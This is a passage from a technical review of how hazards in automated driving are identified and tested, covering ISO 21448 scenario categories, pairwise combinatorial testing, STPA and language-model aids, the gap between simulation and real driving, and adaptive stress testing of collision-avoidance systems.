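A finished table contains only what its writers knew. ISO 21448 therefore sorts scenarios by whether they are known as well as by whether they are hazardous, giving four areas:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A damaged row of cones that the car is known to drive through | An intact row of cones that the car handles |
| **Unknown** | A closure nobody has thought of, where the car would fail | A closure nobody has thought of, where the car would cope |

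The aim is to move as many scenarios as possible into the known, non-hazardous area. Adee (2023) describes how in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, a doctoral thesis carried out with the car-parts maker Bosch. Safety analysis identifies the first known hazardous scenarios. Random tests and road trials then uncover unknown scenarios, many of which prove harmless. Engineers make the hazardous ones safe by improving a sensor or algorithm, restricting what the car may do, or having it hand over control. They can also shrink the operational design domain, but this works only if the car can tell where the boundary is.

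If a simulator run shows the car driving through a two-metre gap in the cones, the scenario moves from unknown to known, but it stays hazardous until the developer has changed the software and repeated the test successfully. It can also become unknown again because, as Adee points out, any change to the system or its surroundings can create new unknown hazards.

A scenario can count as unknown even if every condition in it is already listed. Adee includes cases where the triggering condition is known but the system's response is not, and cases where familiar conditions combine into a new one, such as dense traffic together with a blocked view. He also used data to find a condition that experts had left out of their causal model of why a perception system based on lidar (laser scanning) misses vehicles. The model included blocked views, reflections, vehicles only partly in the sensor's field,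 and weather. He used statistical tests to find scenes where misses were unexpectedly common, and added traffic density to the model as a new triggering condition. One such scene contained cars loaded on a trailer, along with labeling errors, so a person still had to work out which misses were real.

This is also the basis of Adee's criticism of STPA and the older methods. These methods depend on experts, and engineers tend to treat the result as a finished document. Fault trees also usually assume that basic causes are independent, but rain can affect the road surface, the light and the sensor together. His criticism seems fair, but a search through data can only find conditions that somebody recorded and labelled in some form, so it would probably not find a missing cone that nobody had labelled.

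### Describing scenarios in layers

To turn table entries into tests, analysts need a way to describe scenarios without forgetting whole categories of detail. A scheme from German research on driverless cars uses six layers. For the closed lane they would contain:

1. **Road:** a straight freeway, its signs and its old painted lines.
2. **Roadside structures:** a crash barrier along the shoulder.
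3. **Temporary changes:** the cones, the gap and the tape.
4. **Movable objects:** the worker, the police car and surrounding traffic.
5. **Environment:** a dry, unlit night.
6. **Digital information:** the map that shows an open lane.

Adee lists a 2021 study by Scholtes and colleagues that used this scheme, together with expert knowledge and data, to identify what limits a radar's performance. Working through the layers helps a team find what it has left out. For example, a team that had described only roads, vehicles and weather would notice on reaching the third layer that it had omitted cones.

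### Counting combinations

Each layer supplies factors to vary. For the closed lane, ten of these factors could be the lighting, the weather, the width of the gap, the position of the tape, the brightness of the old paint, the worker's distance, the worker's clothing, the traffic on the left, the police car's position and the car's speed. If each factor has five values, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. At one minute per test, running them all would take more than 18 years of simulated time.

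*Combinatorial testing* has a more modest goal. In its pairwise form, every value of each factor must appear at least once with every value of every other factor. Ten factors with five values each make 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125 value pairs. Coverage is the share of these that appear in at least one test. Each test covers 45, so ten hand-picked tests can cover at most 450, or 40%.

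Full pairwise coverage takes at least 25 tests, because any two factors have 25 combinations and a test contains only one. It is possible with 45, as a short construction shows:

- Number each factor's values from 0 to 4. Choose two numbers *a* and *b*, also from 0 to 4, and give the first five factors the values *a*, *a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b*, *a* + 3*b* and *a* + 4*b*, keeping only the remainder after division by 5. The 25 choices of *a* and *b* give 25 tests, in which any two of these five factors take every combination of values exactly once.
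- In the same 25 tests, let factors six to ten copy factors one to five. This covers every pair except where a factor and its copy have different values.
- Add 20 tests in which the first five factors all have one value and the last five all have another. There are 20 ways to choose two different values in order, so these tests cover the remaining pairs.

Real factors are less tidy. Low sun cannot occur at night, for example, so testers have to exclude impossible pairs and adjust the count.

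Pairwise tests can miss any failure that needs three conditions at once. For example, the car might go through the gap only if the gap is wide, the old paint is bright and a truck blocks the lane to the left. Ten factors have 15,000 three-way combinations, and each test covers 120 of them, so 45 tests cover at most 5,400, or 36%. The same 45 tests cover at most about 7% of four-way combinations. Covering every three-way combination would take at least 125 tests.

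Even complete coverage applies only to the listed factors and values. The tests would miss a failure that occurs with a gap of 2.5 metres if the testers chose 2 and 3, or one that depends on whether the worker moves before or after the truck. The results also can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because rare values appear far more often in the tests than on real roads.

### Comparing the methods

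The clearest comparison of hazard-analysis methods, *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), covers conventional software. In the experiment, 21 students at the University of Stuttgart used fault trees, failure mode and effects analysis, and STPA to identify software safety requirements. STPA was the most effective and took the longest. The students had learned the methods in tutorials, so the result may not hold for experienced analysts, and the task did not require them to reason about training data.

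Comparisons on learned systems are much less controlled. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied both failure mode and effects analysis and STPA to three scopes of text-to-image development, making six analyses. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each, with feedback from three co-authors. The hours help estimate how long such analyses take, but the study is weak evidence about which method is better, because one person led all six analyses and could carry ideas from one to the next. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* compared DeepSTPA with ordinary STPA on an automatic emergency braking system, but this was a single case study by the people who had devised DeepSTPA.

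The quality of an STPA also depends on how analysts carry out its last step. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) reports that a more formal procedure for finding causes is more repeatable and often catches previously unknown flaws. The procedure has more rules and takes longer to teach. Thomas co-wrote the handbook and presented the procedure, so independent trials would be more convincing.

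### Language models as aids

Much of STPA is repetitive, which makes it an obvious task for a language model. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested models on real analyses by engineers and researchers and report that the models completed STPA tasks with a "high degree of accuracy". Agreement with an existing analysis is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a model can find a hazard the engineers missed.

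Tetteh and colleagues built a tool that relies less on the model to remember every case. It creates an empty slot for each combination of controller, command and kind of unsafe action, and the model must fill the slot or justify leaving it empty. Across models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system. An early version compared two models' lists by their labels and reported 100% disagreement because the models had given the same controllers different names. A later comparison by shared words still missed many paraphrases, and matching by meaning raised agreement by 43 to 61 percentage points. A team that combines several models' lists could easily mistake such duplicates for new hazards.

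The tool also analysed its own design. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered 18 of the 21 principles meant to govern its analyses, while a weaker pair of models recovered 12. On 20 adversarial prompts, adding the principles raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85. These results show how well the output followed the tool's own rules, but not how many real hazards the tool would miss. Typical faults of such tools include citing safety standards that do not exist and writing requirements too vague to test.

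Human review is still necessary. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) describes how Qi and colleagues tried several ways of dividing STPA between people and language models, using emergency braking and electricity demand management as test cases. They concluded that human experts had to complement the models, which gave inaccurate and inconsistent answers. *SAFARI* (2026) could provide a stronger test because it measures several leading models against real industrial hazard analyses, including their ratings of severity, exposure and controllability.

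Models can also help turn the list into tests. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a framework that turns triggering conditions, such as clutter or a narrow passage, into scenes that run in the Unity 3D engine. The framework stores each scene's description with its test results, so a reviewer can trace a result back to the triggering condition.

### Signs that the list is poor

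Some gaps in the hazard list show up during the analysis. If an unsafe action leads to none of the listed hazards, Leveson and Thomas advise checking whether a hazard is missing. Other gaps show up only when analysts compare the list with real events, which requires a lasting record. Salem and colleagues derive from existing standards a requirement for a *hazard log*, which lists each hazard and the status of its mitigation. Adding the date and origin of each entry makes two further checks possible.

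The first is to match incident reports to entries. The Waymo car that tried to get past a police traffic break would match nothing in the table above, which is evidence of a gap in the list. A car that enters a closed lane after a software update does match a row, so the fault lies with the fix. The hazard, the failure mode and the triggering condition must all match, because an entry such as "car misjudges unusual layout" would fit almost anything. People who didn't write the list should do the matching.

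Analysts can also track how many new entries each session, or each thousand miles of driving, adds to the list. Suppose three equally long sessions add 40, 15 and 5 entries. The fall could mean that the list is nearly complete, or only that the same people have run out of ideas. If a road-works supervisor joins the fourth session and adds 20 more, the list is still far from complete. Analysts should therefore change the people, the city or the source of data before relying on a falling rate, and keep making such changes as long as each one adds many new entries.

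## Testing in simulation and checking the simulator against reality

A finished hazard table lists mostly suspected failures, so testers need to find out which ones actually happen. They run most of the early tests in a simulator, where a car can drive at a damaged row of cones a thousand times without endangering anyone. The results only matter if they would also hold on a road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of this problem and distinguishes two kinds of error. A simulator that is easier than reality creates false confidence, because the car passes tests it would fail on a road, where the same failure could send it into a lane where someone is working. A simulator can also create false alarms, which waste engineers' time on failures that the real car doesn't have.

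### Kinds of simulation

Simulated tests differ in how much of the car and its surroundings is real:

| Test | Real part | Simulated part | Question it can answer about the closed lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of a recorded drive | Sensor recordings, driving software | Nothing | Does the software detect the cones? |
| Closed-loop simulation | Driving software | Road, traffic, the car's motion | Does the car find room to merge when other drivers react? |
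| Closed-loop simulation with sensor data | Driving software, including perception | All of the above, plus camera images and laser scans | Does the car still merge when glare hides the tape? |
| Real computer in the loop | The car's own computer | Everything the computer receives | Does the command to merge come in time? |
| Real vehicle among virtual traffic | The car, on a test track | Other road users, sometimes all sensor data | Do the steering and brakes carry out the merge? |

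Replay is inexpensive and uses real images, but the software's decisions have no effect. Suppose the recorded car merged left before the cones, but the software under test tries to steer through the gap. The next image still comes from the car that merged left, so the recording puts the software back on the correct path many times a second. In a real car, a heading error of half a degree at 65 mph moves the car sideways by about 25 centimetres a second. After four seconds, the car is a metre off course, and its cameras capture a scene that the recording doesn't contain. The other vehicles in a recording don't respond either. If the software brakes hard where the recorded driver did not, the truck behind continues at its recorded speed.

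Good replay scores are therefore weak evidence of good driving. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports a large gap between offline scores and closed-loop performance for the generative planners now common in end-to-end driving, even in new photorealistic simulators. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that planning more often or over a shorter horizon didn't reliably close the gap without effective feedback to guide the software.

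In a closed-loop simulation, each command moves the simulated car and changes the software's next input. The result then depends on how the other simulated drivers behave. If they always make room for a car that signals, merging out of the closed lane will look easier than it is.

Some closed-loop simulators skip the sensors and give the planning software a perfect list of nearby objects. This is fast, but it can reveal only planning errors. A car that handles every work zone in such a simulator could still fail to recognise one on the road. To test recognition, the simulator has to produce camera images and laser scans, either from a hand-built 3D world, as in the widely used simulator CARLA, or from recordings of a real place. A common way to use recordings is *Gaussian splatting*, which fits many small, soft-edged coloured blobs to photographs of a scene and then draws the scene from new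 viewpoints. *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) recommends several layers of simulation, with fast, simple ones to explore how the whole system behaves and slow, detailed ones for its components.

Adding the car's own computer to the simulation exposes delays that a faster office machine would hide. At 65 mph, a car travels almost six metres during a delay of 0.2 seconds. Adding the whole car also tests the real tyres, brakes and steering. Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) describes how University of Michigan researchers drove real automated vehicles on test tracks in Ann Arbor and Ypsilanti among virtual vehicles, which they had trained to make dangerous manoeuvres. A virtual truck can cut in at 65 mph without any risk of a crash. Testers can add the truck to the driving software's list of detected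 objects, but this bypasses perception. To test perception too, they have to draw the truck convincingly into the camera images.

### Matched runs and the worst five

*A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) points out that developers cannot directly create trust in a simulator, but they can provide evidence that its results match reality. This evidence is often weak. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) criticises existing assessment methods for relying largely on suppliers' reports about their own models, which others have few ways to verify.

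Matched runs give outsiders something to check. For the closed lane, a team would lay out cones, tape and a dummy worker on a test track, measure where everything is, rebuild the same scene in the simulator and run the same version of the software in both. It could then compare the *margin*, which is how far before the first cone the car has completely left the closing lane. A negative margin means that the car entered the closed part. In an invented set of 50 matched runs, 45 layouts are ordinary and five are dangerous, with a wide gap in the cones and bright old paint:

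| Layouts | Average margin in the simulator | Average margin on the track |
|---|---|---|
| 45 ordinary | 41.0 m | 42.0 m |
| 5 dangerous | 7.4 m | −1.6 m |
| All 50 | 37.6 m | 37.6 m |

The simulator underestimates the margin by one metre in each of the 45 ordinary runs and overestimates it by nine metres in each of the five dangerous ones, so the overall averages are identical. In the dangerous runs, the simulated margins are 12, 10, 7, 5 and 3 metres, and the car never enters the closed lane. On the track, the margins are 3, 1, −2, −4 and −6 metres, and the car enters the lane three times.

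Other common summaries also miss the problem. If the ordinary margins have a standard deviation of five metres, the correlation between simulator and track is above 0.99. The simulator and the track agree on pass or fail in 47 of the 50 runs, or 94%. Breaking down the verdicts is more informative:

| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes in the simulator** | 47 | 3 |
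| **Fails in the simulator** | 0 | 0 |

The simulator missed every real failure. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks that report this full table and separate routine scenarios from those where the system narrowly passes or fails.

Testers should therefore compare whole distributions, especially their dangerous ends, for example by comparing the lowest tenth of the margins from each source. The same applies to simulated traffic. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) describes Neural NDE, a traffic model whose developers required it to match real driving in the distributions of crash rates, crash types and severity, near misses, speeds, following distances and yielding.

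The team must choose the dangerous group before it sees the track results. In any set of runs, some low margins are partly bad luck, so if the team picked the five runs with the lowest track margins afterwards, even an unbiased simulator would tend to look too optimistic on them. The team should define the group by its layout and run each layout several times, since five runs are too few to tell a systematic error from chance.

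Matched runs also leave some of the simulator's settings uncertain, such as how well the tyres grip. A car travelling at 65 mph needs about 60 metres to stop if it can brake at 7 metres per second squared, but about 84 metres at 5. If it starts braking 75 metres before the worker, it passes the test only with the higher value. More runs at that value would not reveal the failure. Testers have to vary the uncertain settings together across their plausible ranges, because small errors can add up. If a plausible change reverses the verdict, the result is unresolved, and the next step is to measure the grip.

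The team can then state the range over which it has checked the simulator, for example dry asphalt, 30 to 65 mph, standard cones and gaps of up to three metres. UN guidelines on virtual testing recommend that developers justify any extrapolation beyond the scenarios they checked. The range may no longer hold after engineers retrain the driving software or replace a sensor model.

### Measured gaps

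Few studies trace an error from the simulated sensor data to a wrong test result. In their review, Lambertenghi and colleagues sort measurements into four groups: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Only 61 of the 235 studies used measurements from at least two groups, and three used all four.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran one of the more complete comparisons, using a small-scale car on indoor tracks. One driving system was a single network that steered from camera images. The other used laser-based depth measurements to locate obstacles and separate software to plan a path. Each drove matched courses in up to four ways, with these numbers of failed runs:

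| System and course | Simulation only | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual objects added to real sensor data | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, harder course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth-based system, harder course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

On the harder course, the simulator overstated the camera network's failures and understated the depth-based system's. The unfamiliar room is the most relevant case here, because the network's training data came entirely from the other room. The car completed every simulated run in the unfamiliar room but failed every real one. The researchers think the simulator's static visuals hid the change of surroundings.

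The samples are small. With four failures among 16 runs of the depth-based system, all four would fall in the same group of eight by chance about 8% of the time. The mixed tests' good record also comes from a toy-sized car driven indoors, in conditions very different from a freeway at night. Still, the mixed tests consistently matched real outcomes, which suggests that much of their accuracy came from using real sensor data.

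The same experiment found that the simulated car turned too tightly in both directions. Its turning radius was 14% smaller than the real car's for right turns and 45% smaller for left turns. The researchers suspect that the simulator was calibrated on right turns. If so, it was much less accurate even for the mirror image of the turns used to calibrate it.

Neural rendering considerably narrows the visual gap between simulation and reality. In *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) drove a camera-steered research car along a 450-metre residential street in Munich at 20 km/h, then rebuilt the street in the CARLA simulator. They ran the steering network three times each on the real street, on CARLA's own images and on images from Gaussian splatting. The network finished every run on the real street and with the splatted images, but with CARLA's images it left the road or crashed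 after about a fifth of the route each time.

Although the simulated car finished the street, it did not drive like the real one. With the splatted images, 67% of its recorded positions were outside the corridor of the real runs, by half a metre on average. Its steering was also smoother than the real car's. Half a metre may not matter on a quiet street, but it could be enough for a car to clip a cone. The reconstruction included parked cars but no moving ones, so these runs don't test how well it would reproduce a worker stepping aside.

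*DecoupleGS* (2026) compared four neural simulators by giving the same planning network, UniAD, real images and then rendered ones:

| Images | Average trajectory error | Shortest time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.76 m | 3.5 s |
| DecoupleGS | 0.82 m | 3.3 s |
| HUGSIM | 0.94 m | 2.8 s |
| OASim | 1.02 m | 2.9 s |
| RealEngine | 1.15 m | 2.4 s |

DecoupleGS came first in a comparison run by its own developers, so its ranking deserves some caution. All four simulators made the planner look worse than it was, which suggests they are more likely to cause false alarms than false confidence. But the test was open-loop, so the planner's choices never took the car away from the recorded views.

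Reconstruction struggles outside those views. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) used NuRec, a reconstruction-based simulator, to render drives from closed-loop tests, and compared the videos with real ones. The realism of NuRec's videos fell sharply as the car moved further from the recorded path. Videos from a model that generates video instead of reconstructing a scene stayed much more realistic. Realistic video can still be incorrect, though. For example, a generated row of cones could look convincing but have the gap in the wrong place.

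The paper also compared four driving systems on 501 scenes of 20 seconds each, and they ranked in the same order in both simulators. It presents this as direct evidence that the generative simulator can stand in for the real world, which seems too strong, because nobody drove the four systems on real roads and both simulators could share a bias. The scoring also counted a crash or a departure from the road only if it happened within four metres of the recorded path. A US freeway lane is about 3.7 metres wide, so if the recorded car merged left and the tested car entered the closed lane, the tested car would already be close to that limit. A collision with a worker on the far side of the lane might not count.

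### Where there is nothing to compare with

All these checks need real data, which is missing for the situations that matter most here. A team can stage a damaged row of cones on a track, but it cannot ask a real worker to jump out of the way or stage a situation that nobody has imagined. If the simulator closely matches reality on 50 known layouts, that is some reason to trust it on another layout of the same kind, but a much weaker reason to trust it on a flooded work zone or a police traffic break.

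Koopman, Kane and Black point out that even with a perfect simulator, testers would still need to find out which rare events to simulate. That requires driving enough miles to observe them, although much of this driving can be done in ordinary human-driven cars. They also warn against fixing bugs and rerunning the same simulated tests until the software passes, because it is then free only of the bugs those tests can find.

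Engineers can partly address this problem by checking the simulator's components separately. Even if nobody has recorded a bright vest among fallen cones on a wet freeway at night, they can measure how a camera responds to a wet vest, how a laser scanner responds to a cone and how far a car slides on wet asphalt. They can also design tests that isolate one component's error. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) re-ran 50 recorded clips in two ways, once with perception results from the real drive and once with the car's own perception software processing simulated sensor data. The difference in how far the car drifted from its real path then comes from the simulated sensors and the perception software's response to them. In the small-car experiments, when Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the depth-based system the obstacles' true positions, it completed all eight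 runs both in simulation and in reality, so the earlier disagreement came from perception.

This works best for tyres and brakes. Components that are accurate separately can still be inaccurate when combined, because of timing, simultaneous errors and feedback between them. Learned perception is particularly hard to simulate, because a simulated image can look right to a person and still produce a different response from the perception system than a real image would. Testers may also be tempted to leave perception out. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, permits idealised perception in its virtual-testing procedure. That may be reasonable for its limited assessment, but a test with idealised perception cannot show that a car will recognise a closed lane.

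Physical tests of the worst cases are stronger evidence, and mixed tests make many of them safe enough to run. Choosing the cases is difficult because testers usually rely on the simulator to identify them. If testers repeat only simulated failures on the track, they can find false alarms but will miss any failures that the simulator reported as passes. The 50 invented runs included no simulated failures. Testing the layouts with the smallest simulated margins would have worked there, because the simulator ranked the right five layouts lowest even though it got their margins wrong. A simulator that doesn't model the effect of old paint might get the ranking wrong too. Testers should therefore also repeat some randomly chosen simulated passes on the track, including some with large margins.

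A third approach is to put a number on the simulator's error. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, combine a few matched runs with many simulated ones. In simple terms, they take the average simulated result and correct it by the average difference between reality and simulation in the matched runs. For *n* matched runs, *k* further simulated runs and a correlation ρ between real and simulated results, the best version of this estimate has the variance

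Var(*F*)/*n* × (1 − ρ²*k*/(*k* + *n*)),

where Var(*F*) is the variance of a single real result. With 50 matched runs, 5,000 simulated ones and a correlation of 0.9, the estimate is about as precise as one from 250 real runs. With a correlation of 0.3, it is worth only about 55. The simulator doesn't have to be accurate for this. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) notes that, for a related method, the ideal simulator is one whose error is the same in every trial.

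The gain applies to averages. Luo and colleagues say that measuring the extremes is critical but not the focus of their work. In the invented example, where the correlation is above 0.99, the method would give a very precise estimate of the average margin, 37.6 metres, but would not show that the car had entered the closed lane three times.

Other methods bound the simulator's error directly. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) uses as its bound the largest disagreement between simulation and reality in *N* randomly drawn matched trials. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, at most a fraction ε of further trials from the same distribution will disagree by more. Reaching 95% confidence takes 59 trials for ε = 5% and about three million for ε = one in a million. The guarantee covers only situations drawn in the same way as the trials.

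*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) allows for a difference between the simulated and real distributions, but the user has to specify how large it might be. Even a small allowance can be much larger than the rate of a rare failure. If the simulated failure rate is one in a million and the probability of any event may differ by up to one percentage point in reality, the guaranteed upper limit on the real failure rate is just over 1%.

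*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) goes further and derives a bound on the simulator's error that holds, with a stated probability, over all of a system's possible states. Because only some states are sampled, deriving such a bound requires an assumption about how quickly the error can change from one state to the next. Engineers can often defend that assumption for a vehicle's motion, but it is much harder to defend for a network that may detect a person in the open and miss the same person beside a pole.

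## Generating rare and never-recorded scenarios

Engineers can write a test for each row of the hazard table, but a car may enter the closed lane only under a particular combination of glare, cone spacing and traffic that nobody would think to test. Random sampling would rarely produce that combination. Two families of methods find such combinations more often. Search methods run the system repeatedly and adjust its surroundings until it fails. Generative models learn from recordings or text to produce new scenes, and testers can guide them towards dangerous ones.

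### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* (AST) treats the search for a failure as a series of decisions. At each step of a simulated drive, a search algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a swerve by another car. The system under test responds, the simulator advances one step, and the algorithm receives a reward. This is a *Markov decision process*, which reinforcement learning can solve by improving the algorithm's choices through trial and error.

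The goal is the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, explain why likelihood matters: some failure is almost always possible, since an oncoming car can swerve across the road at the last moment. Their reward has three cases:

- *R*ᴇ, a fixed bonus, if the run ends in a failure.
- −*d*, if the run ends without one, where *d* is the distance by which the system avoided failure.
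- log *p*(*x* | *s*) at every earlier step, where *p*(*x* | *s*) is the probability of disturbance *x* in situation *s*.

The logarithm of a probability is zero for a certain event and more negative for less likely ones, so the third case penalises unlikely disturbances. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total reflects the probability of the whole sequence. The miss distance *d* guides the algorithm's search before it has found any failure.

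Suppose the driverless car is four seconds from the first cone. In each second, the algorithm can leave the scene alone (probability 0.90), bring a truck alongside on the left (0.07) or let glare hide the cones (0.03). Entering the closed lane earns a bonus of 100. Otherwise, *d* is the car's margin before the first cone, in metres. Four invented runs might go like this:

| Run | Disturbance in each second | Sum of logs | Outcome | Total reward |
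|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, none, none, none | −0.4 | Margin of 42 m | −42.4 |
| 2 | Glare, none, none, none | −3.8 | Margin of 20 m | −23.8 |
| 3 | Glare, glare, glare, glare | −14.0 | Enters closed lane | 86.0 |
| 4 | Glare, glare, truck, none | −9.8 | Enters closed lane | 90.2 |

Run 2 ends safely but scores better than run 1 because the car merged later, so the algorithm tries more glare. Run 3 ends in a failure, though its sequence has a probability below one in a million. In run 4, the glare delays the merge and the truck then blocks it. That sequence is 70 times as likely as the one in run 3, so it gets the highest reward. This works only if the bonus is large. With a bonus of zero, run 4 would score −9.8, worse than an uneventful drive with a five-metre margin, and the algorithm would favour near misses over failures.

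A tester could try all 81 sequences in this example. With ten steps per second there would be about 10¹⁹. Lee and colleagues handle such numbers with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of the choices tried so far. At each branch, the algorithm picks the disturbance with the highest value of

*Q* + *c*√(log *N* / *n*),

where *Q* is the average reward that followed this choice in earlier runs, *N* is the number of visits to the branch, *n* is the number of times the algorithm has made this choice there, and *c* sets how much it explores. The second term favours neglected choices, so that the algorithm doesn't commit too early to the first failure it finds. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to choose the disturbances, found likelier failures than tree search and found them more efficiently.

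Neither approach needs access to the driving system's internals, so outside evaluators can use AST. The simulator only has to restart, move forward and report failures, likelihoods and miss distances. However, AST needs realistic probabilities, which are hard to supply. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances in successive steps are independent given the situation. In the invented search, two seconds of glare therefore have a probability of 0.03 × 0.03, although glare in one second makes glare in the next very likely. If glare persisted nine times out of ten, run 3 would have a probability of about 2% and would easily overtake run 4. Testers who notice the problem can correct it by including the current glare in the situation *s*. The problem matters especially for learned perception, since a network that misreads a gap in one frame will probably misread it in the next.

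Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the likelihood of every other failure. This limit applies only to single sequences, so thousands of slightly different sequences, each less likely, could together be much more probable. They acknowledge that the search may also stop at a sequence that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

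### Results on aircraft and trucks

Lee and colleagues used AST on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and instructs them to climb, descend or hold their rate. They worked with the team validating it for the US Federal Aviation Administration and received the software as a compiled program whose internal state they could not see. The search therefore controlled only the simulator's random seeds, which determined how the simulated pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. They defined a failure as a near-collision, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

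The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, while random simulation with the same computing time found none. In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the first instruction but before the pilot reacted, so an instruction to climb took one aircraft towards the other. The search also found near-collisions in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In some of these, the aircraft had exchanged conflicting coordination messages in pairs, and all three were instructed to follow the same climb rate. The developers already knew of this problem. The search can miss near-collisions, so finding none doesn't prove that none is possible from that starting position.

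A variant called *differential* AST runs two systems in parallel and rewards a failure in one that the other avoids. In 2,700 encounters, it found 28 near-collisions with ACAS X that the older system, TCAS, avoided. With the roles reversed, it found 39. After a software update, a developer could use it to look for cases where the new version enters a closed lane that the old one avoided. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the basic method to ships.

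Most published failure searches on cars test simple academic driving software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) instead tested a commercial truck planner, with support from the truck developer Torc Robotics. The researchers added errors to the truck's estimate of a nearby vehicle's position while one vehicle cut in front of the other. They compared AST with *diffusion-based failure sampling*, which trains a generative model on sequences of sensor errors, then repeatedly retrains it on the most dangerous 30% of its output.

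| Method | Runs | Share ending in a collision | Average log-probability of the errors | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | Not comparable | No collisions |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.023 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | About 3% | −1,491 | $0.518 |

AST found far more collisions than diffusion-based sampling, but the typical errors in its runs were much less likely, by a factor of about 10⁵⁹⁹ if the probabilities are given as natural logarithms. Some of this gap comes from treating errors at successive steps as independent, but it still suggests that AST crashed the truck with sensor errors that are practically impossible under its own noise model. The collisions found by diffusion-based sampling had likelihoods similar to those of random runs.

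The collisions AST found were also very similar. Warner and colleagues looked for common patterns using principal component analysis, a statistical method that summarises many sequences by a few typical shapes, and found three groups. Replaying a typical sequence from the groups reproduced the failure in every scenario they tried. Engineers can therefore diagnose failures by studying a few patterns instead of hundreds of crashes, but those crashes represented only a few ways of failing.

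Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, show that ordinary adaptive stress testing (AST) can keep finding the same kind of failure. In their crosswalk test, all 25 failures it returned involved a pedestrian moving too close to a car, typically one that had already stopped. They then added a reward for variety, based on the average distance between the new path and those of earlier failures. Of the next 25 failures, 15 were still caused by pedestrians, but four were the car's fault and six involved one car following another too closely. In a separate test, they counted a collision as a failure only if the car had broken a set of formal driving rules for long enough beforehand. Most of the failures then involved improper driving for more than a quarter of the run.

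### Why a count of failures is not a failure rate

The number of failures these methods find doesn't measure how often a system would fail in use. The 18% for ACAS X means that in 18 of 100 encounters, the search found some way for the pilots to fly that ended in a near-collision, not that they were likely to fly that way. Lee and colleagues also cite random simulations of nearly six million encounters, based on the same statistical model of air traffic. A later version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of about 0.017% in those simulations, roughly a thousandth of the search's figure.

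The truck planner's figures of 0%, 3% and 95% all describe the same software, and they differ because each method used a different proposal distribution. A single method's figure also depends on its settings. In Warner and colleagues' trials, changing one penalty moved AST's share of collisions between 45% and 96%. Under certain conditions, testers can convert such results into real-world rates, but only if they recorded how likely the method was to choose each scenario.

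### Learned traffic models and diffusion models

In AST, people specify the possible disturbances and their probabilities. Generative models learn much of this from data. The main kinds differ in what they take in and produce:

| Generator | Input | Output | How testers steer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned traffic model | Map and the first seconds of a recorded scene | Paths of the surrounding vehicles | Adjust its internal variables until a vehicle hits the tested car |
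| Diffusion model | Random noise, usually with a map | Paths or starting positions | Push each step of the generation towards a near-collision |
| Language model | Description, crash report or diagram | A scenario file that a simulator can run | Change the text |
| World model | Recorded drive, video, prompt or scene layout | Camera video, sometimes with laser scans | Change the prompt, the layout or the car's movements |

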